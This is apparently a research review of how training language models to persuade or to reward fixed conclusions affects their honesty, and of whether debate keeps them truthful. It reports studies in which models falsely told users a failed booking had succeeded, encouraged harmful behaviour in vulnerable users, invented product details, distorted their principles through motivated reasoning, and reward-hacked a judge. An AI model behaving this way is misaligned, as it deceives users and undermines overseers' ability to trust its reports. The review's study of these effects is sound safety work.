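These scores measure whether a model corrects users, not whether it accepts correction. A model that pushes back less may have become more sycophantic, which would work against the campaign. The marketing result is therefore a warning that persuasive material can make a model less careful in general, but it doesn't show that the model dismisses evidence against the product.

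### Arguing without being asked

Training a model on arguments can also make it argue without being asked. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) finetuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 1,000 arguments for 56 harmless claims. They removed every argument written to be deceptive. They then tested the model, without instructing it to persuade, in conversations with simulated users who doubted a claim. The table shows how often its first reply tried to win the user over to the claim.

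| Type of claim | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining control, such as ignoring legal limits on AI | 25% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The rate for harmless factual claims also rose, from an already high 91%. The rate changed most for conspiracy theories, which were not in the training text. By contrast, attempts to persuade didn't reliably increase when Chang and colleagues pushed the model's internal activity towards traits such as "evil" or "sycophantic" without changing its weights.

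The model may have learned to argue for whatever claim was under discussion, or it may have learned to disagree with the user. Either would fit the test results, because every simulated user doubted the claim. In the published examples, the original model tends to give both sides or agree with the user, while the trained model often opens by disagreeing. A model that had simply learned to disagree would be a problem for the campaign, because it would also argue with residents who support the charge. Testing the model on users who already accept each claim would show which of the two it had learned.

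In either case, the model becomes less reliable at separating what it says in role from what it says out of role. When the official asks for an assessment, the model may produce advocacy because a skeptical question about the charge resembles the objections in its training. One way to check what training has changed is to ask for a probability as well as an explanation. If the explanation has become one-sided but the probability hasn't changed, training has affected how the model argues more than the beliefs it states.

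### Reactions that imply a belief

The campaign's replies also reveal attitudes, such as confidence in the charge or impatience with its critics. A model may pick these up even if no reply states them. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of about 340 reactions reflected one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or lovable, but rarely used words that named the belief.

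The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire with six possible replies to each question, one for each belief. The questions covered topics that weren't in the training, including how people cope, what they notice and how they explain events. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect. The choices also reflected the particular belief, not just a more positive or negative mood.

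The training also changed how the models answered factual questions. On questions both versions could answer correctly, models trained to react as if they were incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to react as if they were capable. This suggests that the attitude in a set of replies can affect a model's stated confidence even if the replies contain no relevant facts. Replies that always sound certain might make a model too ready to answer, but Wu and colleagues didn't test advocacy.

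The effect was strongest when the model learned the reactions as its own replies. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift was 22.0 points for the model's own replies, 16.5 when the same sentences appeared as another person's thoughts, and 11.2 when they appeared as examples on a therapy worksheet. Attributing the campaign's replies to a named spokesperson might therefore weaken the effect, but probably wouldn't prevent it.

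One part of the questionnaire asked how a person would respond to evidence against the belief. Choices there also moved towards the trained belief, by 8 to 19 points. This is limited evidence of motivated reasoning. About a sixth of the training examples had asked a similar question, so the researchers left these results out of their main analysis. The models were also choosing among ready-made replies, not revising an estimate after reading something new.

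### Has anyone tested training on rebuttals?

A limited search found no study that trains a model on rebuttals of criticism and then measures how it weighs contrary evidence, though two recent papers come close. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) trained six models, on 400 examples each, to resist persuasion by identifying rhetorical tactics. On one of two measures, GPT-4o mini's resistance score rose from 60% to 99%, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's rose only from 13% to 14%. Training can make some models much harder to persuade, but a model that rejected good evidence as firmly as rhetorical tricks would also score well.

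*Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) concerns models edited to give a chosen, often false, account of a person's views. A grading model checks whether they maintain that account when challenged. It is instructed to ignore factual accuracy and to put an answer in the top category if it keeps to the chosen account and supports it with consistent evidence, so an edited model can succeed by skilfully dismissing a correct objection.

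Existing results give good reason to expect that a campaign's training will raise the model's stated belief in the campaign's claims. Slocum and colleagues observed this with both documents and conversations, although their training text asserted a claim rather than replying to objections. The effect also seems likely to spread somewhat to other topics, though how much varies a lot with the model and the tone of the text.

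The evidence on dismissal is weaker and mixed. Models with planted claims explained away contradictions, but they accepted search results that plainly contradicted those claims. Training on rebuttals could make them less willing to accept such results, because a model might treat the university study as one more objection to defeat. This is plausible because Chang and colleagues showed that a habit of arguing can carry over to new topics, but a habit of writing rebuttals doesn't necessarily change the probability a model gives afterwards.

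A fairly small experiment could settle the question. Researchers would train one copy of a model on the campaign's objections and rebuttals, a second on the same objections with replies that concede the good ones, and a third on documents that simply state that the charge cleaned the air. Each copy and the original model would give a probability before and after reading the university study, and separately before and after reading a version of the study with the opposite result.

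The researchers should compare changes in odds rather than percentage points, so that a copy's starting confidence doesn't distort the result. If the rebuttal-trained copy discounted the unwelcome study more than the other copies did, but not the welcome one, the training would have taught it to dismiss unwelcome evidence. If the third copy did the same, believing the claim would be enough to cause the bias, and the rebuttals might add nothing.

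## What happens when a model is rewarded for one conclusion or for persuading?

The campaign's model imitates replies that staff wrote. The staff could instead let the model find its own replies and reward it either for reaching their conclusion or for persuading residents. The first reward depends only on the model's final answer, and the second only on how much a listener's opinion shifts. Staff can give either reward without checking whether the arguments are true or the reasoning is fair.

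### Reward for a conclusion

The most direct test of rewarding a conclusion used harmless questions. Howe and Carroll trained four versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to advise on choices between a payoff now and a larger one later, or between a safe option and a gamble. They rewarded each version for recommending one kind of option: sooner, later, safe or risky. A version scored 1 for recommending its assigned option and 0 otherwise, even when the other option was plainly the better deal.

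Each version wrote out its reasoning before it answered. In each of ten rounds, it attempted about 230 questions 16 times each. Training then made the highest-scoring attempt at each question more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely. Only the recommendation affected the score, apart from a small penalty for bad formatting. But the training applied to the whole attempt, so it also made the reasoning before a rewarded recommendation more likely.

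Howe and Carroll then gave the models new questions, along with a "constitution", a list of principles that called for the opposite of the choice they had been trained to make. For example, they told the model rewarded for immediate payoffs to look for the greatest long-term benefit. The longer a model had trained, the less often it followed the principles. It still discussed them in its reasoning, but increasingly distorted them to fit the trained choice. In one case, the model used a principle about being helpful to justify taking the immediate payoff, and played down the principle about long-term value by writing "I may not even need it in a year".

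The model rewarded for caution found reasons for caution in principles that favoured risk, and the model rewarded for risk did the reverse. Any general leaning towards caution that a small model might have couldn't explain both results. The design works like the random assignment of sides at the debating tournaments, since the only systematic difference between the two models was which option earned the reward.

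Howe and Carroll measured the trend with 1-to-5 ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which were usually within a point of a human rater's. When scores of 1 and 2 were counted as genuine reasoning and 3 to 5 as motivated, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80 out of a maximum of 1. That is good agreement, but Gemini was given the principles, so it could detect when a model was heading for the wrong option. Its ratings worsened about as fast as obedience did, and may partly measure disobedience. Other evidence suggests that the justifications were at least superficially plausible. As training went on, a small monitoring model increasingly approved violations after reading the reasoning, even though it had caught them when shown only the answer.

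The test prompt also made rationalization easy by asking the model to say which answer it thought was correct before working through the principles. When Howe and Carroll simply told the models to follow the principles, they obeyed more on average, but in most settings their obedience still fell as training continued. They ran each experiment only once and on one model, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

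These models distorted their instructions rather than evidence. Whether to wait for a larger payoff is partly a matter of taste, and no study could settle it. The closest case for the campaign would be a model rewarded for concluding that the congestion charge cut pollution. Suppose the council official tells it to give most weight to studies that compare the city with similar cities, as the university study does. The model might agree with that principle and then argue that a comparison based on six monitors doesn't really count. Howe and Carroll didn't give their models anything like the university study, but their results make this worth testing for.

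### Reward for a user's approval

The same pattern had appeared a year earlier in a different kind of training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) rewarded Llama 3 8B for positive feedback from simulated users, then let the trained model write private notes before replying. The notes were heavily slanted towards justifying whatever the training had rewarded. The researchers called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). The training hadn't included any written reasoning, so a model's reasoning can become slanted even if only its replies were rewarded.

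The models often learned to do worse things than flatter users. In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip, and the booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users tended to give bad feedback when the model admitted the failure. After training, the model often said that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

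Williams and colleagues trained a model in a setting modelled on therapy, where only some users could be won over by encouraging their harmful behaviour. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background and encourage that behaviour, while behaving properly with the rest. A campaign that trained a model on residents' ratings could run into the same problem. If a few residents gave high ratings to comforting falsehoods, the model might learn to tell those falsehoods only to people like them, and an official asking in a neutral tone would probably never see one.

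### Persuasion and accuracy

A campaign probably cares more about whether people change their minds than whether they enjoyed the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured attitude change directly. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Their three studies covered 19 models and 707 issues.

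Open models with no special training in persuasion moved people by 7.3 points on average. Letting the scoring model pick each reply raised that by about a third. Leading commercial models achieved 9.8 points without this method and gained only 0.6 points from it, perhaps because their candidate replies were more alike, which gave the scoring model less to choose between.

The researchers then had a model with web search rate the accuracy of every factual claim from 0 to 100. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. Most changes that increased persuasion lowered that share:

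| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the scoring model (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Finetuning on persuasive dialogues (open models) | +0.3 points, could be chance | +4.9 points |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | +2.3 points across all models | From 78% to 62% in GPT-4o (March 2025) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

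The scoring model, which most closely resembles a reward for persuasion, reduced accuracy the least. The prompt reduced it much more, although it involved no training. With the prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. If we take the figures as 25 and 10, the number of accurate claims rose from about 8 to 15, while the number of inaccurate ones rose from about 2 to 10. Only about half of the 15 extra claims were therefore accurate. The model seems to have used its more reliable facts first and then added weaker ones.

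On this explanation, the falsehoods were a by-product and didn't themselves change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues found some support for it. When they told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it didn't become more persuasive. The number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims.

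The researchers estimated that a conversation combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move people by 15.9 points. It would contain about 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition. A campaign that measured only the change in residents' opinions would have good reason to choose that combination and would not detect the extra errors.

### Imitation and preference training

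Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant benefit from finetuning on persuasive dialogues, but an experiment published in October 2026 found the opposite. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. They trained a small Llama model in three stages and tested the texts it wrote after each stage:

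1. They finetuned it on conspiracy websites. Without this stage, the model still refused some requests to be persuasive.
2. They finetuned it on persuasive arguments.
3. They gave it pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had persuaded people more. This is called preference optimisation.

Texts from the second stage changed readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the first. The third stage added 0.03, which could easily be chance. Its preference pairs came from the same collection as the second stage's arguments, so the model may have had little left to learn. A separate set of preferences might have helped.

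In Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment, texts that GPT-4 wrote with a persuasive prompt and details about the reader had no more effect than neutral texts. This is puzzling because a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. Dalmiere and colleagues also hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and the effect of each version depended on what readers thought beforehand. Their experiment is still a reason not to assume that a model trained on the transport campaign's own replies will be a weak persuader.

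They didn't check whether the texts were true. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment, finetuning on persuasive dialogues made the open models more accurate, possibly because many of the dialogues came from a stronger model. A model trained to imitate careful staff might also become more accurate, but one trained to imitate conspiracy websites probably wouldn't.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

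Testing every reply on real people is expensive, so a campaign might use simulated ones. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, or social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between two messages written from the same material. El and Zou then trained each model on the message most of them preferred and on the private reasoning that led to it. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

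Another model, GPT-4o, checked each new message against the original material for misstatements. The paper's summary presents the results as three trade-offs. Sales rose by 6.3% while deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, vote share rose by 4.9% while disinformation rose by 22.3%, and engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation rose by 188.6%. The sales comparison combines a gain from one training method with a rise in deception from the other, and the vote-share comparison also combines two different models. The next table covers only text feedback and compares each model with its own untrained version.

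| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Messages with misstatements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Misstatements became more common in five cases out of six, but most messages had none, and some of the changes are tiny. Each test used 1,024 items, and only about three more of Llama's sales pitches contained a misstatement after training. The number of Qwen's social media posts with a misstatement rose from about 17 to 49, which is much harder to dismiss. Llama's posts won more contests and also became more accurate, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

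El and Zou repeated the experiment with audiences defined by age, income and similar facts instead of personality. The models again became more persuasive, and misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average. But disinformation in the election statements didn't rise on average. The way a campaign describes its simulated residents could therefore affect how honest its model becomes.

El and Zou tested the sales pitches on real people, and the gain in persuasion carried over. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama's pitches to the original model's 56.2% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. El and Zou didn't run this test for elections or social media.

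The models were instructed to stay truthful, but the simulated audience couldn't enforce this because it saw only the two messages and not the product description, biography or article behind them. In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case didn't mention what the case was made of. After text feedback, the pitch praised its soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A customer choosing between the two pitches would naturally find the silicone appealing and couldn't know the model had made it up.

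### Dialogues that reduced conspiracy beliefs

Persuasive models don't always mislead people. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to answer their particular reasons for believing it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

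*Science*, which published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that an error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data that September, which cover 2,044 people in the main analyses and still show a fall of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The main finding therefore looks sound. It also doesn't seem to depend on one style of conversation, since *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people and eight versions of the dialogue, reports that most changes made little difference.

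Checks on dialogues of this kind have found few false claims. These dialogues were more accurate than Hackenburg and colleagues' political conversations, possibly because the model was arguing for something true, nobody had trained it to persuade, and researchers checked its facts.

The fact-checking is the least likely reason. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked their models' claims, and they checked far more of them. Checking claims after a conversation measures how accurate the model was but doesn't affect what it said.

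The lack of persuasion training can't be the whole explanation either, because a prompt asking for facts was enough to lower GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 points. A later experiment also produced misleading dialogues without persuasion training. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was told to argue either for or against it and was allowed to lie. Across several leading models, they found no consistent advantage for the truth. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than people who heard the case against it.

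The truth did have some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguments for one. People who heard the case against a conspiracy theory also wrote much better mock social media posts about it, while hearing the case for it had little effect on people's posts. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories.

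When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. This suggests that the truth of a cause matters mainly because it gives the model more accurate material to use. A model arguing against a conspiracy theory can fill a whole conversation with true and relevant facts, while a model arguing for one soon runs out and has to invent some or argue badly.

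The amount of published material probably matters as well. Writers have been refuting the best-known conspiracy theories for decades, and much of that writing is in models' training data. The training data probably includes far less about the details of British policy, even when the side the model argues for has a good case. The same applies to the congestion charge. The campaign may be right about bus speeds and wrong about pollution, but its model's training data won't include much about either in this city. If the model needs 25 claims to persuade a resident, it will probably have to guess at some.

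### A reward with no term for truth

In these persuasion experiments, the reward did not depend on accuracy, and neither did the reward for the mock prosecutor, which was trained on a juror's probability of conviction. Such a reward favours whatever persuades the audience, true or false, so its effect on accuracy depends on whether the audience can tell true claims from invented ones.

Suppose the campaign trains its model on simulated residents. A true reply, that buses now run two minutes faster, moves the average resident 4 points towards the charge. An invented one, that asthma admissions have fallen by 12%, moves a resident 6 points. But a resident who looks up the asthma figures feels cheated and moves 10 points the other way. If a fraction q of residents look them up, the average effect of the invented reply is

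6 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 6 − 16q

This is greater than 4 whenever q is less than 1/8. So if fewer than one resident in eight checks, training will favour the invented reply, even though nobody at the campaign asked for it. El and Zou's simulated audiences saw only the messages, so they couldn't check a detail such as the silicone, and q was zero. El and Zou suggest that real users might do better, because they know things that aren't in the message and can punish a fabrication.

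If true and invented replies are equally persuasive, the reward doesn't favour either, and accuracy depends on which kind the model produces more readily. This might explain why Llama's social media posts improved while Qwen's got worse, though El and Zou didn't test it. It also fits the prompt for facts leading GPT-4o to make more claims than it could get right. In each case, accuracy depends on the model, the topic and the audience, and the trainer has done nothing to control it.

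The campaign could change this by penalizing false claims in the reward. It could also let a well-informed opponent reply, which might have much the same effect as raising q.

### False claims and a changed response to evidence

The persuasion experiments measured what models told other people. None of them gave a model new evidence and asked it, out of role, how much its estimate had changed. A model can mislead residents and still read the evidence correctly.

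The clearest example is Hackenburg and colleagues' scoring model, which made conversations less accurate without altering the model that wrote the replies. The council official could therefore still get that model's original assessment by asking it directly.

A model can also slant its reasoning without stating anything false. Howe and Carroll's models could reach the rewarded recommendation by stretching one principle and playing down another. A congestion-charge model could likewise mention only real weaknesses in the university study but give them far too much weight, and a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with its answer.

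El and Zou's training could plausibly produce both faults, because it strengthened both the winning messages and the private reasoning behind them. A model might learn to think only about what will sell, and keep doing so when someone asks for an honest assessment. A tester could check this by running the comparison proposed for the campaign's model on the trained and untrained sales models, using a good and a bad product report instead of the two pollution studies.

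## Does training against an opponent keep arguments honest?

An opponent with the hospital data could tell a resident that the campaign's model had invented its asthma figure, and training might then stop favouring the invention. Courts similarly rely on each side to challenge the other's claims. Researchers have trained models to argue against an opponent and compared them with models trained to persuade without one.

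### The economic case for advocates

One argument for using advocates concerns how hard they look for evidence, not how honest they are. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider a decision-maker who pays others to look for evidence. The decision-maker can't see how hard they look, so their pay can depend only on the decision that follows. Evidence on both sides tends to cancel out and leave policy unchanged, just as if nobody had looked. An impartial investigator who has found evidence for one side therefore has little reason to look for evidence for the other.

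Suppose a council will extend the congestion charge if it gets only favourable evidence, scrap it if it gets only unfavourable evidence, and leave it alone if it gets both or neither. Searching for each kind of evidence costs £1,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. The council pays a bonus only if the policy changes, because a bonus for no change would reward an investigator who did nothing. If the investigator makes one search, the policy changes 30% of the time. With both searches, it changes 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least £1,000 / 0.12 = £8,333 to make that search worthwhile, and the council pays £3,500 on average.

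If the council instead hires an advocate for each side and pays whichever one gets their way, each search wins the bonus 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of the time. A bonus of £4,762 is then enough, and the two advocates together cost £2,000 on average, which just covers the searches. If searches succeeded at least half the time, no bonus of this kind would make a single investigator do both searches. A single investigator who found evidence on each side would also gain by hiding half of it. Chulyoung Kim's *Partisan Advocates* (2014) extends the theory to pay that depends on the evidence supplied as well as the decision, and also concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

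Like the council, a model's trainer can often reward only the verdict, not the fairness of the search behind it. But the economic argument assumes that advocates can hide evidence and can't forge it. Language models can make up evidence, so the case for having them debate needs a further assumption.

### Is a lie easier to refute than to defend?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training models to debate each other before a human judge, as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Each debater gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. If lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, telling the truth should be the best way to win.

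That assumption can fail. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes the main difficulty, which theorists call the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater can sometimes produce a false argument that an equally capable opponent can't refute in a reasonable time. For example, a model might defend the clean-air claim with a 50-step statistical analysis that contains one error. The opponent may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to find the error.

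Li and colleagues propose rules that make such arguments harder to use. Suppose a debater says that 60 of 90 studies of congestion charges found cleaner air, so most studies support the charge. If the conclusion is false, at most 45 studies found cleaner air, so the debater has misreported at least 15 of the 60. An opponent who checks one of the 60 at random has at least a 25% chance of finding a misreported study, and ten independent checks raise that to at least 94%. But if the debater claims only 46 of 90, a single misreported study could overturn the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 46 to find it. Under the proposed rules, the opponent can win by showing that the argument is this fragile.

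Li and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. The proof covers questions that debaters can break into smaller ones without making the overall answer depend on just a few of them, and it assumes that the judge answers the smallest questions correctly. Experiments are needed to show whether real models learn to argue honestly.

### Training for debate and for consultancy

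The best controlled comparison comes from Arnesen, Rein and Michael's *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained copies of the same base model, a version of Llama 3 8B, either for debate or for consultancy, in which one model argues an assigned answer with no opponent. Each question was about a short story that the models could read but the judge couldn't, and had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The judge, a finetuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the speeches, including quotations marked as genuine.

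In a debate, two copies of the model each defended one of the two answers. Each gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. A consultant also gave two speeches but had no opponent, and it defended the correct answer half the time.

The reward for a speech was the confidence the judge would have in the speaker's answer at the end. To estimate it, the researchers sampled two speeches at each turn, played out the rest of the exchange from each, and averaged the judge's final confidence. If the two speeches earned rewards r₁ and r₂, training pushed the model to prefer the first with probability

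1 / (1 + e^(−k × (r₁ − r₂)))

where k was 7 for debate and 10 for consultancy. In a debate, a speech that left the judge 70% confident would be preferred to one that left it 50% confident with a probability of about 0.80. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a model could earn just as much by defending a wrong answer well.

Both kinds of training made models more convincing. The debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the share of cases in which the consultant convinced the judge rose from 36% to about half. But only debate training made the judge more accurate. On 433 new questions, the judge's accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts, while training consultants made no difference to its accuracy.

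Training also changed how the models argued. By the end, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had at the start. Consultants quoted 70% less, though this estimate is very uncertain. In their second speeches, 98% of the quoted material repeated their first. Debaters' win rates with the original judge and with a different one, an untrained GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently learned what worked on one particular judge.

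The researchers also gave the judge speeches by consultants for both answers, to see which part of a debate was useful. The figures are averages over different stages of training.

| What the judge had to go on | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's speeches | 68% |
| Speeches for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Speeches for both answers, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

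Most of debate's 9-point advantage came from the judge hearing both sides. The judge did just as well with one-round debates, in which the debaters didn't reply to each other. So the experiment supports having an opponent, but doesn't show that models defeat lies by refuting them.

A model trained to rebut criticism without a live opponent resembles the consultant. The congestion-charge model reads an objection before it replies, but the objection comes from a fixed list and no opponent answers its reply. If the model misdescribes the monitors during training, nobody points out the error to the resident. The model is also more one-sided than Arnesen and colleagues' consultants, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

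### When the judge can see the evidence

An opponent in the story task can help just by quoting a passage the judge hasn't seen, but the council official can read the whole university study. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this easier situation with coding problems and visual puzzles. The judge saw the full problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, then read either that model's defence of the answer or a debate between that model and a critic. The critic was free to agree, and none of the models had special training.

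Debate helped in three of the five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, it scored 7 to 16 points higher than consultancy on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, mainly because judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. With only five pairings, this explanation is tentative. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later version with added maths problems, describes the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

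Again, removing the later rounds made no measurable difference. One independent critique provided most of the benefit, so skill at rebuttal may matter less for finding the truth than an advocate's trainers would expect.

### Debate training and reward hacking

In the story experiment, debaters were assigned their answers and only the judge's performance was measured. A trainer would also want to know whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model supplies the score. They trained one Google model both to solve difficult maths problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, which didn't change during training, voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward was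 the fraction of votes in its favour, r, and the critic's was 1 − r.

A solver trained without a critic kept earning more reward, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. It was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer, and the peak was slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. A model rewarded directly for correct answers reached 77.3%.

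Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the extra 2 points. A trainer with an answer key can stop training when accuracy peaks, but most questions have no answer key. A campaign doesn't have one for whether its charge reduced pollution, so it couldn't tell when the answers had stopped improving while the reward kept rising.

The critic's behaviour is more worrying for the campaign. Its instructions called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, because it received more reward when the judge voted against the solver. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. A critic told only to present the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

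The critic resembles the congestion-charge model more than the solver does, because its reward always favoured the same verdict. Telling an advocate to concede good objections may therefore achieve little if its reward penalises concessions. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the model for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do so reasonably well, so the critic wasn't simply unable to recognise correct solutions.

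The benefits of debate also depended on the rules. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer responses and won almost every time, so the researchers limited its responses to 50 to 150 words. They think debate training will teach players to exploit the judge unless trainers restrict them. They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems, in which a weaker judge also provided the reward. The solver in that experiment also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections.

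It isn't clear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment published a test that involved no training. It generated many solutions and critiques and picked the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but picking the most damaging critiques improved accuracy almost no further. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions for its main results, and selecting among outputs can't reproduce everything a model would learn over a long training run. A fixed critic may be enough at first but fail once the solver has learned to get past it.

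### Human judges and weaker AI judges

People seem to benefit from debate more consistently than models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

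Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started well below the other, so the gap of about 9 points between their final scores is a more cautious estimate of the benefit. Consultancy made people more confident but no more accurate, and the same might happen to a resident who hears only from the campaign's model.

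The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was just short of statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the score expected from guessing. A campaign that trains its model on simulated residents therefore can't assume that adding an opponent will help the simulated residents as it helps people.

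Some judges also kept the beliefs they had been assigned. The researchers gave models either a true or a false general belief about each topic. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Debates may make an existing belief easier to keep because they include arguments for it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief, however, rose from 4% to 20%. The prompt told judges to answer from the assigned perspective unless the arguments were strong enough to change it, so these figures partly reflect how each model followed that instruction.

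### Do models argue better for what they already believe?

If models argue truths better than falsehoods, they might do so partly because they believe the truths. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with moral dilemmas and disputed questions, which have no agreed answer. They asked four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, for their own answers five times, then reworded the questions and asked again. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers. The models then argued both sides, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

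All four models won more often when they defended the answer they had given while not playing a role, and the same was true in consultancies. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

But the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions. When both sides spoke at once, it chose its more common answer to a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. Suppose the debaters' own answers matched that preference on 80% of questions. Even if belief had no effect on how well they argued, they would win 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 71% of the time when defending what they believed. The 80% is invented, but models trained on similar text probably share many opinions. Separating the effect of shared opinions from the effect of belief on argument quality would require questions on which the debater and the judge disagree.

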